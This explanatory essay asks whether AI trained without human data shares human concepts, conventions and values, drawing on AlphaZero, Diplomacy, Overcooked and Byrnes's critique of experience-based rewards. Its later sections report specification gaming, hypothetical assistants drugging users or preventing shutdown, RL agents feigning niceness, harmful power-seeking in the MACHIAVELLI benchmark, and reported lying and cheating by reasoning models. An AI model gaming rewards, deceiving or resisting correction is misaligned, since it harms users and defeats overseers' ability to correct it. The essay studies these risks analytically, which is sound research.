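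The last repair tested whether the blind spot came from convolution, an inductive bias of most Go programs. Convolution wasn't the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, although they don't rule out a weakness of neural networks in general. Image classifiers and language models, which do learn from human data, also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them. The attacks on KataGo therefore can't show whether studying human games would have prevented the blind spot.

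### Which human biases disappear

Learning from scratch avoids biases that exist only in what people say and write. A system trained without human text has no reason to associate names common among Black Americans with unpleasantness, as GloVe did, unless its environment rewards it for doing so. It also has no bias toward answering "no" to questions about what someone should do. It would also avoid omission bias if its reward counted only results, but designers could reintroduce that bias by penalising harm from actions more than harm from inaction.

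Biases that reflect real differences between groups are harder to avoid. An agent that learned in real workplaces would encounter the same link between occupations and gender that GloVe learned from text. If it then chose nurses by gender, it would be treating gender as the learners in the boat race treated colour. Where prejudice has affected pay, promotion or medical spending, a reward based on them can pass that prejudice on to the agent.

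Self-taught systems avoid some human errors of reasoning but make others of their own, which may be harder to notice. People have long known that they underestimate how long their projects will take, so a manager can allow for it. The self-taught Go program KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals used it to study the game. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its weakness until they trained a program to look for one.

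## Do systems trained from scratch share people's concepts and conventions?

KataGo's trouble with rings shows that a self-taught program can beat every human and still lack an idea that beginners pick up easily. If such gaps were common, people would struggle to tell a self-taught system what they wanted or to understand its plans. A system might also share people's concepts but not their conventions, which are rules, like driving on the left, that people follow mainly because everyone around them does. Systems trained from scratch have learned many human concepts on their own, at least in games, but have done much worse with conventions.

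### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess only by self-play, so any human concepts in its network can't have come from human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looks for such concepts by writing each one as a function that takes a position and returns a number. "Has both bishops" returns 1 or 0, while other functions score how freely the pieces can move or how safe the king is. Many of these functions came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose evaluation rules people wrote by hand.

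AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers called activations. For each concept and each layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple formula called a linear probe:

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{z} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations, and the fitting procedure chooses $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to bring $g$ as close as possible to the concept's true value on up to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty keeps most of the numbers in $\mathbf{w}$ at zero, which limits how much the probe can compute by itself. If the probe still predicts the concept in new positions, the network has probably already computed it. The score, $r^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

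A probe of the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after 64,000 of the million training steps. Other probes detected quite accurately whether the opponent was threatening checkmate or could capture the queen. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning depended mostly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important later. People learn chess in roughly the same order, though AlphaZero's opening play did not follow the history of human opening play.

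The probes barely detected some concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. That may be a fault of the probes, because the penalty makes it hard to detect concepts that depend on many pieces at once. Even when a probe for king safety succeeds, the network may be computing something that only correlates with it in ordinary games. A probe also can't show whether the network uses the information to choose its moves.

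### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only the concepts someone thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not have. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations and looked for the simplest directions that could explain its plans. They then kept only concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and that helped another AI program that didn't already have them.

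Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts. In one position, most players would use a rook to capture a pawn or piece on the right-hand side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to its back row to regroup its pieces on the left. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters were better at finding the moves it would choose.

Schut and colleagues report that the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the traditional principles of chess. They suspect that people learn which ideas belong to which kinds of position and stop considering the rest, and that AlphaZero never formed this habit. This supports Silver's view that human examples can narrow what a system considers. It also suggests that people can understand at least some of what a self-taught system discovers. But the second test excluded concepts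 that were hard to teach, and the pupils were among the world's best players, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge most people could learn.

AlphaZero and human chess players have the same rules and the same goal. A threat to the queen matters to anyone trying to win, so it isn't surprising that both learn to notice one. The overlap might be much smaller for an agent with a different goal, or for concepts such as fairness that don't affect the agent's reward.

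### Would any good learner find the same concepts?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason to expect overlap outside games, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Suppose $X$ is the position and speed of every air molecule in a car's tyres, and $Y$ is how the car handles. Almost everything in $X$ that affects $Y$ is contained in a short summary, the air pressure $f(X)$:

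$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid f(X))$$

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many everyday human concepts are summaries that help with prediction, and that a wide range of learners would therefore discover them. For example, a program that had to predict how a car handles would benefit from tracking tyre pressure, which summarises the effect of many air molecules, even if nobody had taught it the word. The argument is stronger for "tyre" than for "insult", because a learner that never has to predict how people react has little use for a summary of what offends them.

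Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea about neural networks in 2024, the platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the claim that larger and better models represent the world in increasingly similar ways, whatever their design, task or type of data, because they are approximating the same underlying reality.

A common way to test this is to compare which items each network treats as similar. If $N_A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items whose activations are closest to those of item $i$ in network A, and $N_B(i)$ is the same for network B, their average overlap across $n$ items is

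$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

For example, one network might place a picture of a wolf closest to a husky, a fox and a coyote, and another closest to a husky, a fox and a snowy forest. They share two of the three neighbours, so this picture scores 2/3. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the early results supported Huh and colleagues, because more capable models agreed more closely.

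Later tests have weakened the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that large networks can get high similarity scores by chance, and that searching many layers for the best match raises the scores further. After correcting for both effects, they still found that models place the same items close together, but found little evidence that models share an overall arrangement. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction may have removed the evidence of overall similarity, and they regard the question as open.

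*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights and found that they were more alike in how they processed a question than in how they reasoned about it. On one similarity scale, where 1 means identical, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared designs and data. It compares the models to mammals, whose brains process the first stages of vision in similar ways but differ greatly in how they plan and decide.

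Shared training data makes it hard to apply these results to learning from scratch. Two networks trained on similar photographs may agree only because they learned the same photographers' habits. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that apparent agreement may partly reflect accidental correlations. A better test would compare a network that learned from human text with one that learned by acting in the world. But as *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out, the hypothesis remains largely untested for models that predict the effects of actions. For now, AlphaZero is better evidence that a system can learn human concepts without human data, although it plays only board games.

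### Human-like concepts and learning values

Sharing people's concepts could make their values easier to learn. Suppose a household robot steals some sweets and its owner gives it a penalty of 10 points. If the robot rates the similarity between stealing sweets and stealing a coin at 0.8, a simple learning rule predicts a penalty of 8 points for stealing a coin. If it rates the similarity at only 0.1, the rule predicts 1 point, and the robot may have to steal a coin to learn the actual penalty.

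In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this idea with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver. They asked 200 people how similar the actions were to one another, and another 200 to rate them for morality, honesty, fairness or one of seven other qualities. Simple learning agents then used the similarity judgments of about 20 language models as their "concepts". Each agent made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions. Its reward for each choice was the human rating of that action, with some random variation. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

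The more closely a model's similarity judgments matched people's, the better its agent did. For morality, the closeness of this match had a correlation of 0.63 with the average rating of the agent's chosen actions when it faced new actions, and −0.69 with the number of immoral choices. Results were weaker while the agents were still learning, and those with more human-like concepts made slightly more immoral choices during that period. Wynn and colleagues say that these choices were mostly mild cases just below the cut-off, and that the same agents made far fewer severe ones.

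The researchers also adjusted each model's similarity judgments step by step towards the human ones, and performance improved for every model. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations, which compare models that also differ in other ways. However, human-like concepts gave no reliable advantage in predicting how difficult people would find a new action, a judgment that varies from person to person.

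As a control, the researchers had one agent treat two actions as similar if their descriptions had similar numbers of letters, which is very unlike how people judge similarity. When learning morality, this agent made 594 immoral choices out of 1,000, while an agent that used the human judgments made 38. When the reward was the length of the description, the agent that compared lengths learned more safely.

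The study shows that unfamiliar concepts can make values slow and dangerous to learn, but it doesn't show that a system trained from scratch would have such concepts. Although all the models had learned from human text, their agreement with people's similarity judgments ranged from 0.06 to only 0.40, so human data doesn't guarantee human-like concepts. Good concepts helped the agents learn values from human ratings but could not replace those ratings, which came from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

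### Why conventions are harder

Concepts can come from the structure of the world, but that structure doesn't determine which side of the road people drive on. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. If a share $q$ of drivers keeps left, a newcomer's expected score is $q$ for keeping left and $1-q$ for keeping right. When everyone keeps left, or everyone keeps right, no driver can do better by switching alone, so both arrangements are equilibria.

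Agents that practised only with one another would settle on one side, as groups of language models settled on a letter in the naming game. Both sides earn the same reward, so the agents could not learn from more practice which one people use. They would need evidence of human behaviour, from data during training or from watching people afterwards.

The cooking game Overcooked has the same difficulty on a small scale. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve it (*CooT*, 2025). They can't stand in the same place, so they need compatible ideas about who fetches what and which way to walk around the counter. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, made a simplified version of the game into a standard test of cooperation. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves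 but much worse with people, because they expected their partners to play as they did. Agents trained with a model of recorded human play cooperated better with people.

### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a much harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack only if the support order exactly matches the attack order. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they have to guess each other's intentions from their moves.

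Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without any human data. In a version for two players, France against Austria, it beat leading human players decisively. Its average score over 26 games was 78% after a correction for luck. A game in which one player's gain is the other's loss has no problem of conventions, because an equilibrium strategy won't do worse than its guaranteed result, whatever the opponent does. (Like KataGo, DORA fell short of such a strategy, and a program trained only to exploit it won about 90% of their games.)

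The researchers put one copy of a program into seven-player games with six copies of another. If all seven were equally good, each would average a seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
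| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |
| Program that began with human games, then used self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| DORA | Program that began with human games, then used self-play | 2.2% |

SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs than DORA did among six SearchBots, so DORA was not simply a weak player. Two versions of DORA that differed only in their random starting points also did badly when they played together. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each training run probably settled on its own equilibrium. Players may have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and a newcomer with different expectations will issue orders that don't match anyone else's.

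### The human anchor

Starting from human games helped, but self-play can gradually erase what a program learned from them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept a permanent link to human play, called a human anchor. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the agent plays $a$, $u(a)$ the expected value of playing it, and $\tau(a)$ the probability that a human would play it, according to a network that imitates recorded games. The agent maximises

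$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The first sum is the agent's expected result. The second measures how far its choices diverge from human ones, and is zero if they are identical. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for diverging.

A little algebra gives the best policy. If $\pi^*(a) = \tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, the whole expression equals $\lambda \log Z$ minus $\lambda$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. A divergence can't be negative, so the agent does best when $\pi = \pi^*$, which means that

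$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{u(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, although A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the moves have weights of $0.9$ and $0.1 \times e \approx 0.27$, so the agent plays B about 23% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the weight of B rises to $0.1 \times e^5 \approx 14.8$, and the agent plays B about 94% of the time. A larger $\lambda$ anchors the agent more strongly to human play and therefore preserves more human error.

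If A and B are equally good, the exponential factor cancels out, and the agent plays each move exactly as often as people do, however small $\lambda$ is. This makes the method well suited to conventions, because the agent follows human data when options are equally good but can depart from it when the difference in value is large enough. However, the anchor preserves harmless habits as well as useful conventions. The agent also cannot find a good move if the imitation network assigns it zero probability.

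The new program, Diplodocus, used the anchor both in self-play and when choosing its moves. It modeled other players with a range of $\lambda$ values, some quite high, but usually used only 0.0001 for itself. It therefore predicted that the others would play like people and searched for a strong reply.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, none of whom knew which player was the program. The two versions averaged 27% and 26%, and came first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which program was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

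Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too large to prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people. A program that learned to respond to imitated human play but had no anchor of its own also did well, scoring 23%. But the comparison with DORA is fairly convincing, because Diplodocus also did much better than DORA in separate games against a mixture of other programs. The anchored versions scored 28% and 29% in those games, while a program that started from human games and then trained by self-play without an anchor scored 15%. That program became worse at predicting human moves as it trained.

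### Cooperating with people without human data

DJ Strouse and colleagues addressed this problem in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained several Overcooked agents by self-play from different random starting points and saved copies of each at different stages of training, so that some were skilled and others clumsy. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of these copies. People did better with this agent than with one trained with a model of human play, and they preferred it as a partner. The method, called fictitious co-play, works because an agent trained with many kinds of partner can't rely on a private convention.

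This is a counterexample to the idea that cooperation with people always requires human data. The approach works best when people's habits fall within the range of the training partners' habits, and partners that differ only in their random starting points may not be varied enough. *PopGen* (2026) tested several agents with programs that did only part of the work. When the partner served soup but never fetched onions, an ordinary self-play agent didn't fetch any either, so they made no soup. When the partner loaded the pot without starting it, the same agent picked up a dish about 22 times per game and served nothing. The fictitious co-play agent also concentrated on serving and did little when its partner was already serving. An agent trained by the paper's own method fetched about five onions per game when its partner fetched none.

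Other recent work varies the training partners and settings further. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes agents that practised with varied, imperfect partners and cooperated better with 40 human players than the comparison agents did. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports similar gains from varying the kitchens as well as the partners, based on tests with people on two layouts.

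An agent can also learn a partner's habits during play. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) estimates what kind of partner it has and adjusts as the game goes on, and it worked well with people. The agent in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) similarly chooses among several ready-made strategies to suit the partner's apparent intentions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a kitchen in a newer version of the game where only one cook can see the recipe, so the other has to work it out from what the first cook carries.

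These agents need no human data before they meet people, but they still learn about human conventions from people. Watching people can be much more efficient than preparing for every combination of conventions in advance. If a community has ten independent conventions with two options each, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations. An agent would need 1,024 partners to practise with one of each kind, but only ten observations if it could watch people follow each convention once.

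Overcooked has few conventions, and a mistake delays the players by a few seconds. Human language has an enormous number of conventions, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that agents inventing their own way to communicate would almost certainly not arrive at English. They think methods that avoid human data have had some success in simple settings but have not yet matched people in large cooperative ones. Social conventions can also be hard to learn by observation, since people often keep a promise or a secret without anyone else noticing, and an agent that learned these rules only from complaints would have to break them first.

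## Without human data, where would an AI's values come from?

An agent could learn every human convention by watching people and still have no reason to follow any of them. In reinforcement learning, an agent's goals depend on its reward function, so anyone who wants to train an AI without human data has to explain where a good reward function would come from. Silver and Sutton have proposed one that relies mainly on measurements of the world. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, thinks it would produce an AI that didn't care about people at all.

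### Rewards from measurements

Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible grounded rewards, including energy consumption, income and hunger. An agent could learn to maximise any one of them, but Silver and Sutton accept that this wouldn't make a good general assistant, because users want different things. They therefore sketch a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network takes in the user's request and the agent's experience, and combines the relevant measurements into one number. Users occasionally report how satisfied they are, and further training adjusts the network to fit their reports.

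In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements $x_i$, and learning happens at two levels:

$$r_w = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_w(t)\Big], \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w H(\pi_w)$$

At the inner level, the agent looks for the policy $\pi_w$ that earns the most reward over time with the current weights $w$. The outer level adjusts the weights to maximize user satisfaction, $H$. Most of the learning takes place at the inner level, where measurements are plentiful, so the system needs only occasional human feedback.

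Suppose a user asks a health assistant to improve their fitness. At first, each day earns one point per thousand steps, one point per hour of sleep, and half a point for every beat per minute by which resting heart rate is below 70. Evening walks would lead to 8,000 steps, 7.5 hours of sleep and a heart rate of 66, worth 8 + 7.5 + 2 = 17.5 points. Runs before dawn would lead to 15,000 steps, 5.5 hours of sleep and a heart rate of 64, worth 15 + 5.5 + 3 = 23.5 points. The assistant recommends the runs, and the user complains of exhaustion. If this feedback raises the value of an hour's sleep to five points, the walks are worth 47.5 points and the runs 45.5, so the assistant recommends the walks instead.

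The values in this example come from the user's request and complaint, which are both human data. So under this proposal, a system could manage with only a little human data, but it would still need some. The reward network also needs information about what "fitness" means before it can pick out heart rate and sleep. Pretraining on human text would supply that information. Without pretraining, a system would have to infer the meaning from users' reactions, and its early guesses could be unpleasant for them.

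### Gaming the measurements

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees with much of Silver and Sutton's forecast but not with their plan for the reward. His main worry is specification gaming, or scoring well on the reward function in a way its designers did not want. His *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) describes a real program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever.

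The health assistant could do something similar. Byrnes points out that if a wearable tracker counts the steps, the assistant could score higher by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Suppose it does this while the user takes the evening walks, and the tracker registers 100,000 steps instead of 8,000. If each thousand steps has weight $w$, cheating adds $92w$ points. Feedback can make $w$ smaller, but cheating still scores higher unless $w$ is zero, and then the assistant has no reason to encourage walking.

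A more capable assistant could earn its reward in more harmful ways. It could drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force them to exercise and stop them from switching it off. An assistant rewarded for a Spanish exam result in five years' time could bribe the examiner. Byrnes calls the set of possible weightings a "100-dimensional snake pit", because choosing among them doesn't help if they all reward dangerous behaviour.

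Byrnes acknowledges that he is criticising a fairly crude reading of the proposal. Silver and Sutton's reward network could consider measurements together instead of weighing each separately. For instance, it could compare the tracker with the user's location and ignore steps recorded while the user stayed in the kitchen. Byrnes replies that a cleverer reward function changes the form of specification gaming but doesn't eliminate it, because the agent could then falsify the location too.

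In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers that if an AI making paperclips began to upset people, their reactions would change its reward before it paved over the world. He doesn't claim to have the answers and says much more research is needed. In their essay, Silver and Sutton compare adjusting the reward in this way to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

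But signs of distress are measurements too. An agent that loses reward when people look unhappy could make them happier, or it could threaten or drug them until they looked happy. The comparison with human goal-setting also assumes that the person can still change the goal. Byrnes accepts that developers can keep correcting bad rewards for some time and will build impressive, profitable agents that way. He expects this to stop working when agents plan well enough to anticipate the correction and prevent it. Whether Silver's answer is adequate therefore depends a lot on how capable the agent is. It may well be enough for a health app that can only send messages.

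Rewarding only short-term results would make elaborate schemes less worthwhile. An assistant that gets its whole reward within an hour has little reason to spend years acquiring power. Some of Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind have studied a related technique called MONA, which is meant to stop agents from carrying out long plans that people don't understand. But Byrnes points out Silver and Sutton see such plans as one of the main benefits of learning from experience. Byrnes thinks, with regret, that long-term goals are probably necessary for very capable AI.

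### Learning the wrong goal

Even with a perfect reward function, an agent might learn the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent learns a goal that agreed with the reward in training but differs from it in new situations. An agent that plans ahead has to choose between plans before it receives any reward for them, so it relies on a learned estimate of how much reward each will bring. Suppose the health assistant trained only with healthy young adults, whose measurements always improved with more exercise. It might learn to pursue exercise itself, and push a user with a heart condition too hard. The low reward that followed would correct its estimate, but only after the user had been harmed.

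Byrnes gives the example of the many people who avoid an addictive drug even though they would find it intensely rewarding if they tried it. This is wise from the person's point of view. But if a designer had intended the drug as the reward, an agent that avoided it would be refusing to do what its designer wanted. Byrnes mentions that specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation might cancel each other out, but sees no reason to expect this.

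### Knowing what people want

An agent that lived among people would learn a great deal about what they want, but Byrnes thinks it is a misunderstanding to hope that it would therefore come to want some of the same things. He gives the example of a man called Ahmed who is queueing for ice cream. Someone watching Ahmed learns what he wants and that queueing is a way to get it. This knowledge gives them a reason to join the queue only if they already like ice cream.

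Most people respond to others with more than curiosity. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which make fitting in or seeing a friend happy rewarding in itself. An agent whose reward consists of heart rate and step counts has no such drives.

Language models are different, he argues, because pretraining turns observed human behaviour directly into the model's own behaviour. For a base model, the probability of an action $a$ in situation $s$ is simply its estimate of what a person would do:

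$$\pi(a \mid s) = \hat{p}_{\text{human}}(a \mid s)$$

An agent that plans by reinforcement learning uses its predictions in another way:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

Here $s'$ is what might happen next, and $V(s')$ is the agent's estimate of the reward it can get from there. What the agent has learned about people helps it predict $s'$, but doesn't directly affect which outcomes $V$ rates highly, because that depends on the reward.

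Suppose people in a collection of stories usually return lost wallets. A base model trained on the stories will probably continue a new story with the wallet being returned, and if it were choosing actions, it would tend to return wallets too. A reinforcement learning agent that had learned the same fact would predict that owners expect their wallets back, but it might return one wallet to win someone's trust and keep the next if nobody was looking.

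In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes estimates that about 99% of a current language model's skilled behaviour comes from imitation. He illustrates this with the chance that a model writes a difficult proof correctly, using figures he describes as guesses. The chance might be $10^{-50}$ for a network with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Pretraining therefore improves the odds by a factor of $10^{47}$, and the later steps improve them by a factor of 300. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining's share is $47/(47 + 2.5)$, or about 95%, so the example doesn't quite support the 99%. It still shows why he thinks a language model's kindness is usually what it appears to be: the model mostly behaves like the people in its training text, who are rarely kind as part of a plot.

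Byrnes expects a powerful agent trained entirely by reinforcement learning to be indifferent to people by default. If such an agent seemed nice, he writes, it would almost certainly be pretending. He argues that good habits would not carry over. Cooperation might serve an agent's goals in 95% of situations, but that would give it no reason to cooperate in the other 5%.

Indifference does seem likely if the reward reflects people's interests only through a few measurements. The prediction about pretence needs more assumptions. The agent would need goals that extend well into the future, an understanding that people might interfere with them, and enough skill at deception to expect to succeed. A simple agent can be indifferent without plotting anything, as most software is. Training might also produce a collection of habits instead of a consistent planner, and some cooperative habits could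 then persist where they no longer benefited the agent. Nobody knows whether they would survive as the agent became better at reasoning about its own interests.

### Reward and harm in text games

Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested part of this argument in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, which introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. The benchmark consists of 134 text adventure games in which the player reads a scene and picks from a list of actions. The games contain more than half a million scenes, which a language model labelled for deception, injury, attempts to gain power and other kinds of harm.

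The benchmark compares an agent's harmful acts with those of a player who chooses at random, whose score is set at 100. If random play led to 50 deceptions in a game and an agent committed 60, the agent would score 120 for deception. Pan and colleagues trained one kind of agent by reinforcement learning, using the games' achievement points as its reward. They compared it with agents based on language models, including GPT-4.

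The reward-trained agent earned more points than the language models, but it also did more harm and sought more power than an agent that played at random. The language models were less harmful, and instructions to behave morally made them less harmful still. Pan and colleagues also gave the reward-trained agent what they call an artificial conscience, a language model that recognised harmful actions and made the agent less likely to choose them. The agent then did less harm but earned fewer points, so they concluded that reward and good behaviour conflict, but not completely.

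These results agree with Byrnes's prediction, but the comparison is imperfect. The reward-trained agent practised each game, while GPT-4 did not. The games were also human writing, and their writers decided which actions earned points, so an agent would learn to steal if a game rewarded theft. The artificial conscience reduced harm by bringing human data back in.

Most later evidence concerns language models that received a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Foom & Doom 2* mentions reports from heavy users that recent reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* warns against describing this behavior in OpenAI's o3 as reward hacking, because the examples came from ordinary use, when the model receives no reward, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it had earned reward by cheating during training. All these models learned from human text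 first. A fairer test would train two agents on the same games, one starting from random weights and the other from a pretrained model, and compare how much harm they did at equal scores.

### Preferences in the state of the world

People leave signs of what they want even when they say nothing. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot that has to cross a room where a vase stands on the shortest route. Its instructions don't mention the vase. But people have been using the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which suggests they have been walking around it on purpose.

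Their method turns this into a calculation. If $\theta$ describes what a person cares about, the probability of finding the room in its present state $s_0$ after $T$ steps is

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{s_{-T},\, a_{-T},\, \dots,\, a_{-1}} P(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The sum covers every history that could have led to the present state, and $\pi_\theta$ describes how a person with those preferences would probably act. The robot then favours the preferences that make the present state most likely.

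Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 10% chance of breaking it on each trip across the room, and someone who does care has a 1% chance. The probability that the vase survives 20 trips is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ in the first case and $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ in the second. If the robot initially thought both were equally likely and the vase is still intact after 20 trips, it should be about 87% sure that the person cares. After a single trip, it could be only 52% sure.

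Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where a program could check every possible history. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended it to simulated robots, using a program that learned to work backwards from the present state. The program could reproduce a skill from a single moment of someone else performing it.

An intact vase is evidence of human behaviour, though weaker evidence than a written rule. The robot also needs assumptions about how people act and what else could have happened. If nobody had ever entered the room, the vase would be intact whether or not people cared about it.

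The present state of the world can also reflect old injustices, as medical spending does. A robot that found steps and no ramp at every office entrance might infer that people want to keep wheelchair users out. The people who paid for the buildings probably didn't think about wheelchair users. So this method could recover some human values without any text, but it might also recover human prejudices. And the robot acts on what it infers only because its designers made people's apparent preferences part of its goal.

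### Social drives modelled on the brain

Most people come to care about others without first learning from internet text, and Byrnes takes this as a sign that a suitable reward function exists. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into a part that learns during life and a part that the genes largely specify. The second part includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it supplies innate drives that work roughly like a reward function. Some of these drives make eating when hungry good and pain bad, while others give rise to compassion, friendship and a sense of fairness.

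Byrnes's *Social drives 1* proposes that a single brain circuit produces both compassion and spite, and divides its effects into four kinds of reward: sympathy, approval, schadenfreude (pleasure at someone's misfortune) and provocation. A very simplified version of the sympathetic and spiteful parts would be

$$r_{\text{social}} = \kappa h$$

where $h$ is how happy another person seems to be and $\kappa$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If $\kappa$ is zero, the other person's feelings make no difference. The same mechanism could therefore lead to kindness, cruelty or indifference, depending on how an agent regards someone.

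An AI with human social drives might inherit human bias without ever seeing human data. It might favour its own group and look down on outsiders, because its designers would have copied the source of favouritism along with the source of kindness. They might be able to keep $\kappa$ positive for everyone, which evolution did not do. But they would first have to understand the real mechanism, and Byrnes says nobody does.

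A reward for making people look happy would also be easy to game. Byrnes thinks the brain partly avoids this because its social rewards depend on a person's own thoughts as well as what they see and hear. Someone who secretly cheats a friend may feel bad even though the friend is still smiling. To build this into an AI, designers would need a reward function that could detect what the AI was thinking about, which is much harder than counting steps.

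Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved this in his later work. He has looked closely at approval reward, the satisfaction of being well thought of. In a discussion of his *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he said he had strong concerns that it wouldn't work in a very capable AI, though he had no proof that it couldn't. A reader of his *Social drives 2* also objected that a wish for approval can keep people enforcing an existing norm, but doesn't explain why they began to punish harmless offences such as unfashionable clothes. Byrnes then suggested that such patterns start for non-social reasons before social motives take over.

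If that is right, a newly built AI with a desire for approval would still need a society to learn from, because a built-in drive could give it a reason to follow norms but would not supply the norms. It might also seek approval from other AIs and ignore people, much as people don't seek approval from birds.

### Cooperation in simulations

The agents that Silver plans to observe in simulations may well learn to cooperate, because cooperation often pays.

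Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, and each can help the other at a cost $c$ to itself and a benefit $b$ to the other. After each meeting they have a probability $\delta$ of meeting again. If each helps until the other refuses, an agent that always helps can expect $(b-c)/(1-\delta)$ in total. An agent that refuses at the first meeting gets $b$ once and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when

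$$\delta \geq \frac{c}{b}$$

If helping gives the recipient three times what the helper gives up, two selfish agents can sustain cooperation as long as they have at least a one in three chance of meeting again.

If one of them is much weaker and can return only a fraction $f$ of the benefit, the stronger agent needs $\delta \geq c/(fb)$. When the benefit is three times the cost, this is impossible for $f$ below a third, because a probability can't exceed 1. This kind of cooperation protects useful partners, and people might not be very useful to a superintelligent AI.

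Byrnes makes a similar point about the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans would have benefited from trading with Native Americans, but many gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking their property. He contrasts this with how working adults treat pets and frail, retired parents. The adults could take what these dependants have, but they don't want to, because they like having them around.

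Silver is therefore right to want to see how agents treat what WIRED called "lesser intelligences". A simulation in which strong agents treated weak ones well despite having nothing to gain would be much more encouraging than one in which equals traded with each other. But designers could see what their reward function produces in a simulation and still not know which reward function to use. Simulated societies can also produce prejudice, as Whitaker and colleagues found, so cooperation within a group may come with hostility towards outsiders.

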